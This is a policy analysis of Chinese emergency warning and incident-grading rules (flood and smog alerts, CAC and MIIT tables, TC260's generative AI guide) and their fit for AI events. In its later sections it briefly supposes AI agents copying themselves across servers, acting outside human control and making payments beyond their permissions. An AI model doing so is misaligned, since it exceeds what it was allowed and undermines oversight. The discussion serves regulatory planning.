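In the officials' defence, the forecasts were flawed. *A Review of Research on the Record-Breaking Precipitation Event in Henan Province*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, reports that all the global forecasting models failed to predict how heavy the worst rain would be and where it would fall. Xinmin Weekly (2021) reported that 24-hour rainstorm forecasts were only 22 to 23 per cent accurate even in countries such as the United States. The magazine didn't explain how forecasters measure accuracy, so the figure does not show that four out of five warnings are false.

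The scale also had no colour above red. Between 16:00 and 17:00 the Zhengzhou weather station recorded 201.9 millimetres of rain, about six times the average hourly rate needed for a red signal. The fifth warning was the same colour as the first, so nobody could tell from the colour alone whether the danger was growing. This would be a problem for any danger that can grow far beyond the top threshold, as some AI events might.

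It is hard to say how many people an earlier order would have saved. The investigators reported that most of the victims across the city were going about their normal activities, which suggests that closing workplaces in the morning would have kept many of them out of danger. But in the hilly areas, where many homes stood beside streams, flash floods and overflowing rivers directly killed or swept away 156 people. Those residents needed to be evacuated, and telling them to stay at home could have made things worse.

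### Beijing's smog alerts

Zhengzhou's officials could claim that they had rarely seen such rain, but Beijing's smog came back every winter, so the city had more chances to adjust its warnings.

At the start of December 2015, Beijing's concentration of PM2.5 (fine particles that penetrate deep into the lungs) passed 600 micrograms per cubic metre, almost 25 times the World Health Organization's recommended limit. People criticised the city for not issuing a red alert (Ma, 2016, *Beijing issues first smog red alert for 2016*). On 7 December, Beijing issued its first red alert (Snyder, 2015, *Why Beijing Just Issued its Most Severe Pollution Alert Ever*). Schools closed and outdoor construction stopped.

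The second alert began on 19 December and was due to last four days. The city ordered factories to close and took half of all private cars off the roads, according to *Beijing issues second red alert as choking smog sets in again* (2015). *Beijing pollution soars but no red alert* (2015) noted that PM2.5 reached 529 in parts of the city ten days later, but there was no red alert.

Beijing's threshold for a red alert depended on how long the smog was likely to last as well as how thick it was. The city issued a red alert when it expected the daily average of the air quality index (AQI), which combines several pollutants into one number, to stay above 200 for at least three days. Three days of moderately bad air could therefore trigger a red alert when a short spell of much worse air did not, which must have looked arbitrary to residents.

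In February 2016 Beijing announced new criteria for air pollution red alerts. From the end of March, it would issue one if it expected the air quality index to exceed 200 for four days, 300 for two days or 500 for one (China Daily, *Beijing to raise threshold for issuing air pollution 'red alerts'*, 2016).

| Forecast | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| AQI of 250 for three days | Red | Not red |
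| AQI of 350 for two days | Not red | Red |
| AQI above 500 for one day | Not red | Red |

Beijing made it harder to issue a red alert for long periods of moderate smog, but easier for short periods of extreme smog, the kind people had complained about. The headline about a higher threshold is therefore only partly right.

The stated aim was to use the same standards in Beijing, Tianjin and four cities in Hebei province, according to Asia Today's *Beijing to raise "red alert" pollution threshold* (2016). Officials presumably also welcomed having fewer days with closed schools and idle factories. A common system for the wider region followed in October 2016, and nine cities in Hebei issued red warnings under it in early December, as Hong Kong Free Press (2016) reported. It described the threshold as three days above 200 instead of four, so the final criteria may have changed again.

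The city also became quicker to issue warnings. On 15 December 2016, a clear day, people in Beijing received text messages about a coming red alert and possible heavy smog over the next five days. This gave parents time to make plans for their children before the air got bad.

### Missed warnings and unnecessary ones

Every warning system has to trade missed dangers against false alarms. A lower threshold means fewer missed disasters but more schools closed unnecessarily. An emergency official in Guangdong told Caixin's *Cover Story* (2021) that this was "a question about balance between safety and costs".

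Suppose closing a city for a day costs 1 billion yuan and prevents 10 billion yuan of harm if a flood comes. Closing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 10 per cent, so a sensible mayor could close the city and see no flood almost nine times out of ten. The case for acting early gets stronger as the possible harm grows, and it doesn't require an accurate forecast.

The usual objection is that people stop listening after too many false alarms. That probably doesn't explain what happened in Zhengzhou, where Caixin found through interviews that few people or institutions heeded the red warnings and most companies kept normal hours. Ye Qian, a disaster management expert at Beijing Normal University, described the red alert as rare, so people had had few chances to tire of it.

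A simpler explanation, that people took their cue from institutions that hadn't reacted, seems to fit the interviews better than warning fatigue does. He Ru, a public servant, ignored the warning partly because her employer did. She thought it was just a slightly worse rainy season than usual, and her employer said nothing about changing her hours, so she drove to work on the morning of 20 July. By the afternoon her car was almost completely under water. A handful of interviews can't rule out warning fatigue, however.

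Beijing's alerts were harder to ignore because the city closed schools and restricted cars itself. They were also expensive, which gives officials a reason to hesitate before issuing another. Attaching mandatory measures to warnings may therefore reduce how many are ignored but also lead officials to withhold more of them.

The law tries to counter that hesitation. Under Article 95, officials can face disciplinary action if they fail to issue a warning on time or take the measures that go with it, and damage results. The article has no penalty for a careful warning that proves unnecessary. Article 10 does place some limits on overreaction, since it requires measures to be proportionate to the possible harm and, where there is a choice, to interfere as little as possible with people's rights.

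After the flood, Henan disciplined 89 public employees, and Zhengzhou's party secretary was demoted. Global Times' *Investigation report aimed at correcting mistakes behind Henan flood* (2022) says the investigators' report quoted Xi Jinping as saying that he would rather hear people complain about precautions than cry in a disaster. An ambitious official would probably conclude that it is safer to warn too often than too rarely. Warning too often is better than what happened in Zhengzhou in 2021, but it could eventually cause warning fatigue, which the Zhengzhou evidence doesn't show.

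### What AI has and what it lacks

To issue a coloured warning, officials need something to measure before the harm occurs, a way to forecast the harm from it, and someone with the authority to publish the warning. For AI events, only some of these measurements exist, there is very little ability to forecast from them, and it is unclear who has the authority to publish a warning.

AI risk has measurable indicators, such as how well a model performs in tests of dangerous abilities. The National Overall Plan already tells governments to monitor AI safety, so collecting this information would fit within their existing duties. However, AI companies hold most of the records on their own systems, whereas the state owns the gauges that measure rainfall. MIIT's plan requires companies that handle data to report to the local regulator immediately if they think an incident of the large grade or above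 could happen. A similar duty for AI developers could get around this problem and would not need a new kind of law.

Forecasting is the weakest part of applying this system to AI events. Shenzhen can correct its rainfall thresholds each year by comparing them with actual storms, but nobody has a comparable record of AI events to show how often a worrying test result leads to real harm, or how soon. Until there is one, MIIT's method is the more realistic choice, because officials can ask what grade of event might follow without calculating its probability, though their warnings would then be as vague about probability as MIIT's.

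The National Overall Plan puts CAC in charge of coordinating network, data and information security emergencies, and MIIT can issue warnings about data in its own sectors. An AI danger that fits one of these descriptions has an obvious warning publisher, but neither text designates one for other dangers, such as a model that has begun to act outside human control without attacking a network or leaking data. Weather services are well ahead in specifying who can issue warnings. In a letter to its members (2026), the World Meteorological Organization describes new technical rules that include a register of the authorities entitled to issue alerts.

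The State Council could fill much of this gap without changing the law, since it already has the power to set the dividing lines between colours. The powers that come with a warning are harder to adapt. Article 67 lets officials close or restrict places, which makes sense for a riverside market but not for software running in several data centres. Article 73 lets them ban or restrict the use of equipment, but only after an event has occurred. To order a developer to shut down a dangerous system during the warning period, officials would have to use Article 67's clause on other protective measures, which relies on powers in other laws or regulations.

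## The thresholds for network and data security incidents

The two existing Chinese grading tables closest to AI grade incidents by outages, personal records affected and financial losses instead of deaths. MIIT's table covers data security incidents in the sectors it regulates and took effect on 1 November 2024. CAC's table covers cybersecurity incidents on any network in China and took effect on 1 November 2025. Many companies fall under both, and the same incident often gets different grades under the two tables.

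### MIIT's table for data incidents

The table is in an annex to MIIT's data security plan. An incident has to meet only one criterion to reach a grade.

| Event grade | Interruption (telecoms and radio) | Direct loss (yuan) | People whose personal data is affected | People whose sensitive personal data is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 24 hours or more | 1 billion or more | 100 million or more | 10 million or more |
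| Major | 12 hours or more | 100 million to just under 1 billion | 10 million to just under 100 million | 1 million to just under 10 million |
| Large | 8 hours or more | 50 million to just under 100 million | 1 million to just under 10 million | 100,000 to just under 1 million |
| General | Under 8 hours | Under 50 million | Under 1 million | Under 100,000 |

Sensitive data, such as medical and bank records, reaches each grade at a tenth of the usual number of people.

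In telecoms, the hours measure how long networks or information systems stop working or behave very abnormally, and the two highest grades apply only to important or core systems. In radio, they measure how long serious interference or illegal use of a frequency lasts. Manufacturing has no threshold in hours above the general grade. A data incident at a factory is especially major if it stops production "on a large scale" and major if it does so "on a fairly large scale", so two officials could easily grade the same two-day stoppage at a car plant differently.

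An interruption counts only if it results from a data incident, so a phone network that fails for 30 hours because of a cut cable is outside the plan. If an AI system shut the network down by deleting its configuration files, the plan would apply. If it switched off the equipment instead, the phone company could argue that no data had been harmed.

Each grade also has a criterion for threats to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest, and a catch-all for other actual or potential harm. The threat criterion depends partly on the class of data. Chinese rules divide data into general, important and core, according to the damage its misuse could do. Only important or core data can make an incident especially major under this criterion.

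The incident's grade determines the response level, from level I for especially major incidents to level IV for general ones. At level III, the local regulator takes charge. At level IV, the company handles the incident and decides when the response is over, so a developer could have to manage a dangerous event alone if the event had not yet caused much measurable harm. The company can ask the local regulator to change the response level, and the regulator can change it without a request.

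Banks and insurers have their own table, *数据安全事件分级* (data security incident grading), which has almost no numerical thresholds. Any leak of core data is graded especially major, whatever the consequences. A leak of important data reaches the same grade if it has an especially serious effect on the economic order of two or more provinces.

### CAC's grading guide

CAC's table is an annex to its September 2025 measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法). CAC based the table on a national standard, GB/T 20986-2023. *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the lawyer Samuel Yang (2025), gives a detailed English summary of the thresholds. The main ones are below, and again an incident only has to meet one of them.

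| What officials count | Especially major | Major | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Outage of its main functions | 24 hours | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Official or major news website down | 24 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Share of population affected | Over 50% of a province | Over 50% of a city | Over 30% of a city |
| People whose utilities or transport are affected | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
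| People whose personal data leaks | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Direct loss (yuan) | 100 million | 20 million | 5 million |

Incidents below these thresholds are graded general, unless another criterion applies. "Critical infrastructure" here means critical information infrastructure, the networks and systems that the state has designated for special protection because their failure could seriously harm the country. The website thresholds also depend on whose site it is. A 24-hour outage can reach the top grade if it affects a provincial government's website, but not a city government's.

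The guide also grades the spread of illegal or harmful content. According to *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a report from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, this applies when someone attacks or tampers with a website or platform and uses it to spread the content.

| Measure of spread | Especially major | Major | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the home page | 6 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
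| Time on other pages | 24 hours | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Reposts on social media | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Views or clicks | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Internet regulators and police at the provincial level or above can also decide, without using these numbers, that the content has spread widely enough. A fake video that hackers put on a news site could be graded especially major after a million views. If an AI system made the same video and posted it from an ordinary account, these thresholds would not seem to apply, however many people watched it, because nobody had tampered with the platform.

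Older summaries of the guide may give outdated figures, because CAC changed some thresholds after publishing a draft in 2023. The draft made an incident especially major if it affected 30 per cent of a province's population, but the final version requires more than 50 per cent. CAC also shortened the outage thresholds. For the large grade, JETRO gives the draft figures of 30 minutes for a complete infrastructure outage and two hours for an outage of main functions. Yang, Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) and Huld's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (2025) give the final figures of 10 and 30 minutes.

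English names for the grades can also mislead. *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, CBL Translations' English version of the measures without the annex, uses "major" for the large grade and "critical" for the major grade.

CAC also has an older national emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents (国家网络安全事件应急预案), from 2017, which covers response as well as reporting. Local governments have based their own plans on it, including Cangxi county in Sichuan (*苍溪县网络安全事件应急预案（试行）*). Cangxi's plan classes an incident as especially major if, for example, important systems suffer especially serious losses that paralyse them over a wide area. CAC's 2023 draft used almost the same words and added numerical thresholds. It is unclear whether CAC has revised the 2017 plan, or whether it uses the new thresholds to decide who commands a response as well as who must report.

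### When the two tables disagree

The two tables differ most in their thresholds for financial loss. The table below shows grades based on direct loss alone and includes Order 493, the State Council's rules on workplace accidents, for comparison.

| Direct loss (yuan) | CAC | MIIT | Order 493 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | General | General | General |
| 8 million | Large | General | General |
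| 30 million | Major | General | Large |
| 60 million | Major | Large | Major |
| 200 million | Especially major | Major | Especially major |
| 2 billion | Especially major | Especially major | Especially major |

CAC and MIIT assign the same grade only to losses under 5 million yuan or of at least 1 billion yuan. CAC's grade is higher for every loss in between, and two grades higher for losses from 20 million to just under 50 million yuan. A loss of 30 million yuan gets a different grade under each of the three sets of rules.

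CAC's guide and MIIT's table can differ even more on outages. Suppose an attacker corrupts the data that runs a telecoms network, and the network goes down completely for seven hours. If the network is critical infrastructure, the incident is especially major under CAC's guide. Under MIIT's table it is general, because seven hours is below the eight-hour threshold, unless the losses or another criterion raises the grade.

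MIIT grades leaks of sensitive personal data more severely than CAC, which has no separate threshold for such data. If a telecoms company leaks the bank details of 2 million people, the leak is major under MIIT's table but only large under CAC's. The two sets of thresholds are the same for ordinary personal data.

Neither table sets a numerical threshold for leaks of important or core data. The law firm Mayer Brown reads CAC's guide as grading any leak of important data at least "large" and any leak of core data at least "major". Yang's summary is less strict, because a leak of important data reaches each grade only if it poses a serious enough threat to national security and social stability. A cautious company would follow Mayer Brown, but Yang's version seems closer to how the guide works. The grade given to the theft of an advanced AI model could depend on which reading is used, since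 the stolen files might contain no personal records to count and their value could be hard to estimate.

MIIT's plan applies to companies and other organisations that handle data in industry, telecoms or radio. It excludes military data and state secrets, and defence technology and tobacco have separate arrangements. CAC's measures apply much more widely, to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one. They cover damage to networks and business applications as well as data, whether the cause is an attack, a software fault or a natural disaster.

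A carmaker that leaks customer data is likely to fall under both CAC's measures and MIIT's plan, while an online shop would normally deal only with CAC. An AI company that offers a chatbot to the public is a network operator, so CAC's measures apply to it. MIIT's plan may also apply if the company handles industrial or telecoms data.

When both the CAC measures and MIIT's plan apply, the company has to satisfy both. In *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), a CAC official explained that operators must also follow any special reporting rules for their sector. But neither the measures nor MIIT's plan has a rule for choosing between the two grades when they differ. A company could therefore correctly report an incident to CAC as major and not have to report it to MIIT's local regulator.

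The grades' different purposes may explain part of the difference. CAC uses its guide to decide which incidents it needs to know about, and an unnecessary report takes the government little work. MIIT's grades also determine who runs the response, so lower thresholds would send many more incidents to the ministry. But this doesn't explain why MIIT waits eight hours before treating an outage as large, because the local regulator is in charge at that level.

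### Who must report, and how quickly

Under CAC's measures, the deadline for first reporting an incident graded large or above depends on the type of operator. Major and especially major incidents must then be reported to the national authorities by a second deadline.

| Operator | First report | Next report, for major and especially major incidents | Longest total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Sector's protection authority and police, within 1 hour | CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, within 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
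| Central government bodies and their affiliates | Their department's cyberspace office, within 2 hours | CAC, within 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Everyone else | Provincial internet regulator, within 4 hours | CAC, within 1 hour | 5 hours |

Even the slowest reporting route is faster than the seven hours possible under Order 493. When the reporting period starts is less clear. Huld counts from when the incident occurs, but in CBL Translations' version the operator starts grading the incident on becoming aware of it. The second reading is more practical, because an AI system could leak data for weeks before anyone noticed.

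General incidents probably don't need to be reported. Huld and JETRO say this, and the measures set deadlines only for the higher grades. Yang is more cautious, because the measures contain no explicit exemption. He points out that CAC's reporting website offers only the top three grades. However, the form JETRO copied from the same service on WeChat also has a box for general incidents.

MIIT sets time limits for officials but no number of minutes for companies. Companies must judge an incident's grade as soon as they discover it and report it immediately if they think it is at least "large".

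| Who reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Company, for incidents of the large grade or above | Local regulator | Immediately |
| Local regulator, for major and especially major incidents | Ministry's data security working mechanism | By telephone within 10 minutes, in writing within 30 |
| Working mechanism, for major and especially major incidents | Ministry's leading group | By telephone within 20 minutes, in writing within 40 |

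Under the plan, the official deadlines run from the discovery of the incident. Officials presumably count from when they find out themselves, because otherwise the regulator's ten minutes could run out before the company had phoned to report the incident.

MIIT also requires a final summary sooner than CAC does. After a major or especially major incident, the company must send the summary to the local regulator within five working days of the end of the response. CAC allows 30 days after the incident is dealt with, but its rule also covers large incidents.

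Under both sets of rules, the company that had the incident is the first to grade it. Suppose 1.1 million customers' records have leaked. If the company counts 950,000, it can treat the incident as general and probably doesn't have to tell CAC, though under the Personal Information Protection Law it may still have to notify the privacy regulator and the customers. This creates a temptation to undercount, much like the one provincial officials faced when they were close to their death ceilings.

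Companies also have reasons to report honestly. Under the measures, an operator that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. Late, false or missing reports that lead to serious harm bring heavier penalties. Yang notes that fines under the Personal Information Protection Law can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's revenue. But Huld warns that reporting an incident can start an investigation into a company's other data practices, so a company with something to hide may still prefer a low grade.

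### How well the tables fit AI

Both tables would work for an AI event that caused a familiar kind of damage. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a hospital group and leaked 12 million patients' records, the leak would be major under CAC's guide. If the agent shut down a city's power control system for 15 minutes, that would be a large incident even without an estimate of the financial cost.

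Outage length has an advantage over deaths as a basis for grading because computer logs can show it almost immediately, and CAC's ten-minute threshold is low enough to bring officials in early. Financial loss is less useful in the first few hours, when a company may have little idea what an incident will cost. But all of these measures count harm that has already happened.

The tables set no thresholds for what an AI model can do. A model that could help an amateur attack a power grid gets no grade under them until someone uses it and causes damage. JETRO expects few Japanese companies in China to have incidents of the large grade or above, because they handle limited amounts of important and personal data. Incidents at a small AI company with a very capable model and only a few thousand users could also rarely reach those grades, for the same reason.

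The numerical thresholds also don't cover a system's freedom of action, such as whether it can spend money, run code or copy itself without a person's approval. For example, an agent could copy itself to 500 company servers and then do nothing. If it didn't cause an outage, leak any data or cost anyone much money, it wouldn't meet any of the numerical thresholds for a grade above general. Officials could use the catch-all criteria to give it a higher grade, but they would have to decide for themselves how serious the threat was.

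The thresholds also leave out the rate of spread. CAC counts how many times people repost something, but a post that reaches 10,000 views in ten minutes gets the same grade as one that takes a month. The thresholds for personal data leaks have the same gap. Suppose a company finds that an AI system has leaked a million people's records and that the number is doubling every hour. The incident is large when the company discovers it, major after about 3 hours and 20 minutes, and especially major after about 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the company waits four hours to report and the province takes another hour, 32 million people's records will have leaked by the time CAC in Beijing hears about it.

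The report should cover how the incident is developing and what further harm it could cause. If the operator can't work this out before the deadline, it can first send the basic facts and the harm so far. The rest is due within 24 hours according to CBL Translations, but within 72 hours of the first report according to JETRO and the official form that Yang translates. Three days would be far too long for the leak above, although operators must also report important new developments promptly. MIIT's plan is better in one respect, because local regulators must tell the ministry immediately if they think a major or especially major incident could happen.

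The reporting form could record an AI event, but it has no category for one. JETRO's copy lists nine types of incident, including cyberattacks, equipment faults, operations that break the rules and latent security risks. Companies could have filed AI events under almost any of these, so an official looking for past ones would have to read the descriptions. Adding a box for AI would be easy and would start to build the record of past events needed for warnings.

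The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI that calls for stronger risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. JETRO describes the article as a statement of principle that puts no direct obligations on companies. It gives regulators another reason to collect information about models' abilities and behaviour, but they would still need to decide which test results or actions should raise an event's grade.

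## The grading of incidents in generative AI services

CAC and MIIT grade incidents mostly by outages, leaked records and financial losses, so their tables can miss a chatbot that gives millions of people dangerous answers without an outage or a leak. TC260 wrote its emergency response guide for generative AI services (生成式人工智能服务安全应急响应指南) for incidents like this. Summaries by lawyers, journalists and policy trackers include the three factors that decide an incident's grade, but not the guide's grading table or any numerical thresholds.

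### Advice to companies

TC260 published a draft of the guide on 18 December 2024 and took comments for less than two weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024). China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) gives the final version's date as 15 September 2025. TC260 released it on 22 September, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree.

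The guide is not binding, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. It belongs to a series of "practice guides" (实践指南). TC260's secretariat publishes these to explain standards and give practical advice, according to the preface to a later draft in the series, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026).

However, TC260 wrote the guide to help companies follow CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI services, which are binding. Regulators enforce the binding rules. In September 2025, CAC announced that it had ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app whose operator had skipped a required safety assessment, as Merits & Tree report. A company that had a serious incident and no emergency plan would probably find it useful to show that it had at least followed the guide.

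The guide covers companies that provide generative AI services and the government departments that deal with incidents in those services. TC260's later draft defines such a service as one that generates text, images, audio or video for the public. If the same definition applies here, the guide does not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, even if it is far more capable than the company's public chatbot.

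### Ten categories and four grades

The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) explains that these categories follow section 5.1 of GB/T 20986-2023. CAC's thresholds are based on the same national standard. Its predecessor, GB/Z 20986-2007, came out fifteen years before ChatGPT, so TC260 has adapted a scheme designed for computer networks.

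The summaries list three of the ten categories: information content, data security and cyberattacks. CAC's incident reporting form probably uses the same classification, in which case the other seven include rule-breaking operations and latent security risks.

The last of these could matter for dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet. In 2025, China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, reported on a test in which 559 hackers looked for flaws in 15 AI products from ten Chinese companies. They found 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to large AI models, according to Merits & Tree. If the guide treats a latent risk as an incident, any of these flaws could in principle be graded before an attacker used it. Most would presumably be graded "general", since they had caused no losses.

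An AI incident can fit several categories. If an attacker corrupts a chatbot's training data so that it recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, the incident is an attack on the company's systems, a data incident and a source of harmful content. Such overlap is likely because, according to LexisNexis, TC260 considered causes and attack methods as well as harms when it drew up the categories. The choice of category matters because companies are supposed to prepare different emergency measures for each category and grade.

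The guide covers AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors, according to Zhang and colleagues. But the named categories don't include a system acting outside human control. If an AI agent broke into a server to copy itself, officials could call it a cyberattack. If it copied itself using permissions the company had given it by mistake, the closest category might be a rule-breaking operation or a latent risk.

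The four grades are the same as those in the Emergency Response Law. MLex's *China's TC260 issues draft guidelines for generative AI security-emergency response* (2024) translates them as "particularly significant, significant, relatively significant, or general".

Much of the guide covers how to prepare for and handle incidents. Companies are to set up a response team, hold drills and monitor their services with automatic alerts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). The alerts appear to be for the company's own staff, and none of the summaries mentions red, orange, yellow or blue warnings.

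The measures also include keyword libraries, which help a company detect forbidden text. This may be why the consultancy Trivium China headlined its report on the guide *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), although the report also mentions cyberattacks. A keyword library would do little to stop an agent from misusing a password.

### Three factors in one grade

According to MLex, the guide grades an incident by the importance of the AI service and data affected, the seriousness of the business loss, and the level of social harm.

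The first factor depends on what people use the service for. Ten minutes of wrong answers would hardly matter from a chatbot that suggests films, but could be dangerous from one that tells ambulance crews which hospital to go to. The data affected also count, so an incident at a minor service could be serious if it exposed medical records.

Business loss is the easiest factor to measure, because a company can add up lost sales, refunds and repair costs. It also has the weakest connection to public safety. If losses from a shutdown count, a company that shuts down a dangerous chatbot could receive a more severe grade than one that leaves it running and loses nothing that day.

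Social harm, meaning damage outside the company, matters most in a content incident and is the hardest to measure. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) describes a case study from the draft in which an AI system generated misleading medical information and the provider acted quickly to stop it spreading and correct it. The provider could probably find out how many people had received the information, but would find it much harder to learn how many had changed their treatment because of it.

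Turning three separate judgements into a single grade requires a rule for combining them. CAC's 2023 draft of its own grading guide is the best clue to how TC260 might do this. One condition in that draft combines importance and loss, covering serious losses to important networks and systems. An especially serious threat to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest is also enough on its own for the top grade.

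Under CAC's draft, an incident that meets the conditions for more than one grade receives the highest, because it can be major only if it meets none of the conditions for especially major. If TC260's guide works the same way, severe social harm would be enough for a high grade even if the company lost no money. This rule seems sensible for AI, because averaging the three factors would let a small business loss offset serious harm to the public.

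### What "Level 3 and above" means

Companies are to report incidents at "Level 3 and above" immediately, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the final guide. Less serious incidents go through routine reporting. "Level 3 and above" is ambiguous in English because it doesn't indicate whether level 1 is the least or the most severe.

| If level 1 is | Grades that need immediate reporting | Grades that need routine reporting |
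|---|---|---|
| The most severe | Especially major, major, large | General |
| The least severe | Especially major, major | Large, general |

The first reading is almost certainly right. Werner uses "Grade 1" for a critical incident in the draft, such as harmful content that disrupts public safety. CAC's binding reporting rules, issued four days before the date on the guide, also start at the "relatively large" grade (Morgan Lewis, *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework*, 2025). It would be odd for TC260 to advise companies to treat an incident as routine when the law requires them to report it within hours.

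Digital Policy Alert's summary doesn't give a time limit for "immediate", so a provider would have to look at CAC's deadlines, which give most companies four hours. It would also need to grade the incident twice, using TC260's factors for its own emergency plan and CAC's thresholds for its legal duty to report, and the two grades could differ.

### Grading a chatbot's false answers

Suppose a company runs a general chatbot with 20 million users. After a faulty update, the chatbot tells 300,000 people in one city over five hours that their tap water is poisoned. The company takes the chatbot offline for three hours to fix it, which costs 2 million yuan. Nobody attacked the system and no data leaked.

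This is an information content incident. The company's response team would be the first to grade it, and it might reason like this:

| Factor | What the team can measure | What it has to judge | Plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of service and data | 20 million users, no data leaked | Whether people rely on the chatbot for safety information | Ordinary or important |
| Business loss | Three hours offline, 2 million yuan | Whether this is serious for a company of its size | General |
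| Social harm | 300,000 people received the answer | How many believed it, and what they did next | General to major |

The business loss would also be graded general under CAC's thresholds, because it is below 5 million yuan. For social harm, the team might use CAC's figures for the spread of illegal content, under which 100,000 views are enough for the major grade. But those figures apply to content spread by tampering with a website or platform, and here the company made the mistake itself. It is also unclear whether 300,000 private conversations are equivalent to 300,000 views of a public post.

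The number of people reached is also a poor measure of harm. If most users dismissed the answer and drank tap water anyway, the incident could reasonably be graded general. If thousands of people rushed to buy bottled water and hospitals filled with worried parents, it would be at least large, and major would be easy to defend. The team would have to choose a grade before it knew how users were reacting.

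A different mistake could reach far fewer people and be worse. Suppose the chatbot gave a false answer to only 300 people, but they were kidney patients asking how much potassium they could safely take. Judged by views, this would look a thousand times less serious than the water rumour, though it could kill more people. Officials would need a doctor to tell them that, because the company's server data would not show it.

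In the water case, whether the company reports immediately also depends on the choice between the general and large grades. A team that wanted to avoid attention could call the rumour harmless, and it would be difficult to prove bad faith. An undercount of leaked records is easier to expose, because investigators can recount records more precisely than they can reconstruct how worried a city was.

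The guide would be easier to apply if TC260 gave examples of grading content by subject as well as by audience. For instance, false medical dosages could start at a higher grade than false football results. Officials would still have to decide each answer's subject, but they could do this in minutes by reading it.

### Risk levels for AI systems

China released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework at a cybersecurity conference in Kunming on 15 September 2025, the same date printed on the emergency guide. CNCERT developed it with research institutes and companies, according to Jiang's *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (2025). Version 1.0 was only a year old, but AI had changed quickly. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* points to the move from large models to agents, and to small open-source models that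 made AI accessible to more people.

The new version added a principle on preventing loss of control and proposed principles for grading risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale. Zhang and colleagues note that it is not binding either. The application scenario is the job the system does, such as writing advertisements or controlling a chemical plant. The level of intelligence presumably covers how capable and independent the system is, while scale concerns how widely people use it.

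TC260's January 2026 draft on the security of AI applications shows what this grading could look like. It has five risk levels: low, general, large, major and especially major. An organisation chooses a level in the planning stage, before it designs the system, based on factors including the scenario and the level of intelligence. For the grading method, the draft refers to national standards on classifying AI applications but doesn't give their numbers.

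Each organisation that builds or runs an AI system needs a security maturity rating at least as high as the system's risk level. If a hospital planned a system with a major security risk and its contractor's rating was below that level, the contractor would have to raise its rating or the hospital would have to find another contractor.

The top four risk levels have the same Chinese names as the four event grades, but the two scales differ in almost everything else.

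| | Risk level | Event grade |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | An AI system and its use | An incident |
| Main factors | Scenario, level of intelligence, scale | Importance of service and data, business loss, social harm |
| When it is set | During planning | After someone discovers the incident |
| What it affects | Safeguards and the choice of organisations | Emergency measures and reporting |

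A system's risk level does not determine the grade of its incidents. A system that controls valves in a chemical plant could have an especially major risk level and run for ten years without an incident. If it then displayed the wrong time on a screen for an hour, that would be a general incident at most. A recipe website's chatbot might have a low risk level, but if hackers used it to reach the company's database and stole 10 million people's records, the incident would be major under CAC's thresholds.

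Even so, the risk level could help officials grade an incident. The first factor in the emergency guide is the importance of the service, and officials could start from the risk level when judging it instead of arguing about it during an emergency. In the tap water example, they would already know whether people were meant to rely on the chatbot for safety information.

A system's risk level can become out of date, which may be a useful sign of danger. Under the January 2026 draft, the operator must repeat the security tests if the scenario, the level of intelligence or the number of users changes significantly. If the safeguards no longer work, the system goes back to the planning stage. Suppose a company rated an agent on the assumption that it could only read files, then found that it had been sending payments. The agent would be more independent than the company had assumed, and officials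 would have a reason to treat the incident as more serious than if they considered only the money lost so far.

The organisation using the system appears to choose the risk level itself. If it underestimated the danger during planning, officials who relied on that level would repeat the mistake when grading the incident.

### AI documents from 2026

The January 2026 draft sets no event grades or warning colours. It refers organisations to the September 2025 guide for monitoring, warnings and emergency response. The drafters included the Ministry of Emergency Management's big data centre, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and two state banks, so they had access to people who knew the emergency system well. They may have thought that the existing four grades were enough, or that grading belonged in another document.

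The draft says organisations should prepare for emergencies by planning ways to take over a system with one click, return it to an earlier version or shut it down. Robots and other systems that physically interact with people need a stop control that is easy to operate. The draft also encourages organisations to arrange in advance to help victims of serious accidents immediately, without first establishing who was at fault. This would be useful when investigators can't explain why an AI system acted as it did.

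It particularly emphasises being able to shut down or switch to a backup in a "major security incident" (重大安全事件), but doesn't define the term. If "major" means the formal event grade, the organisation can't know in advance which incidents will reach that grade. The safest approach is to have the shutdown ready for every incident.

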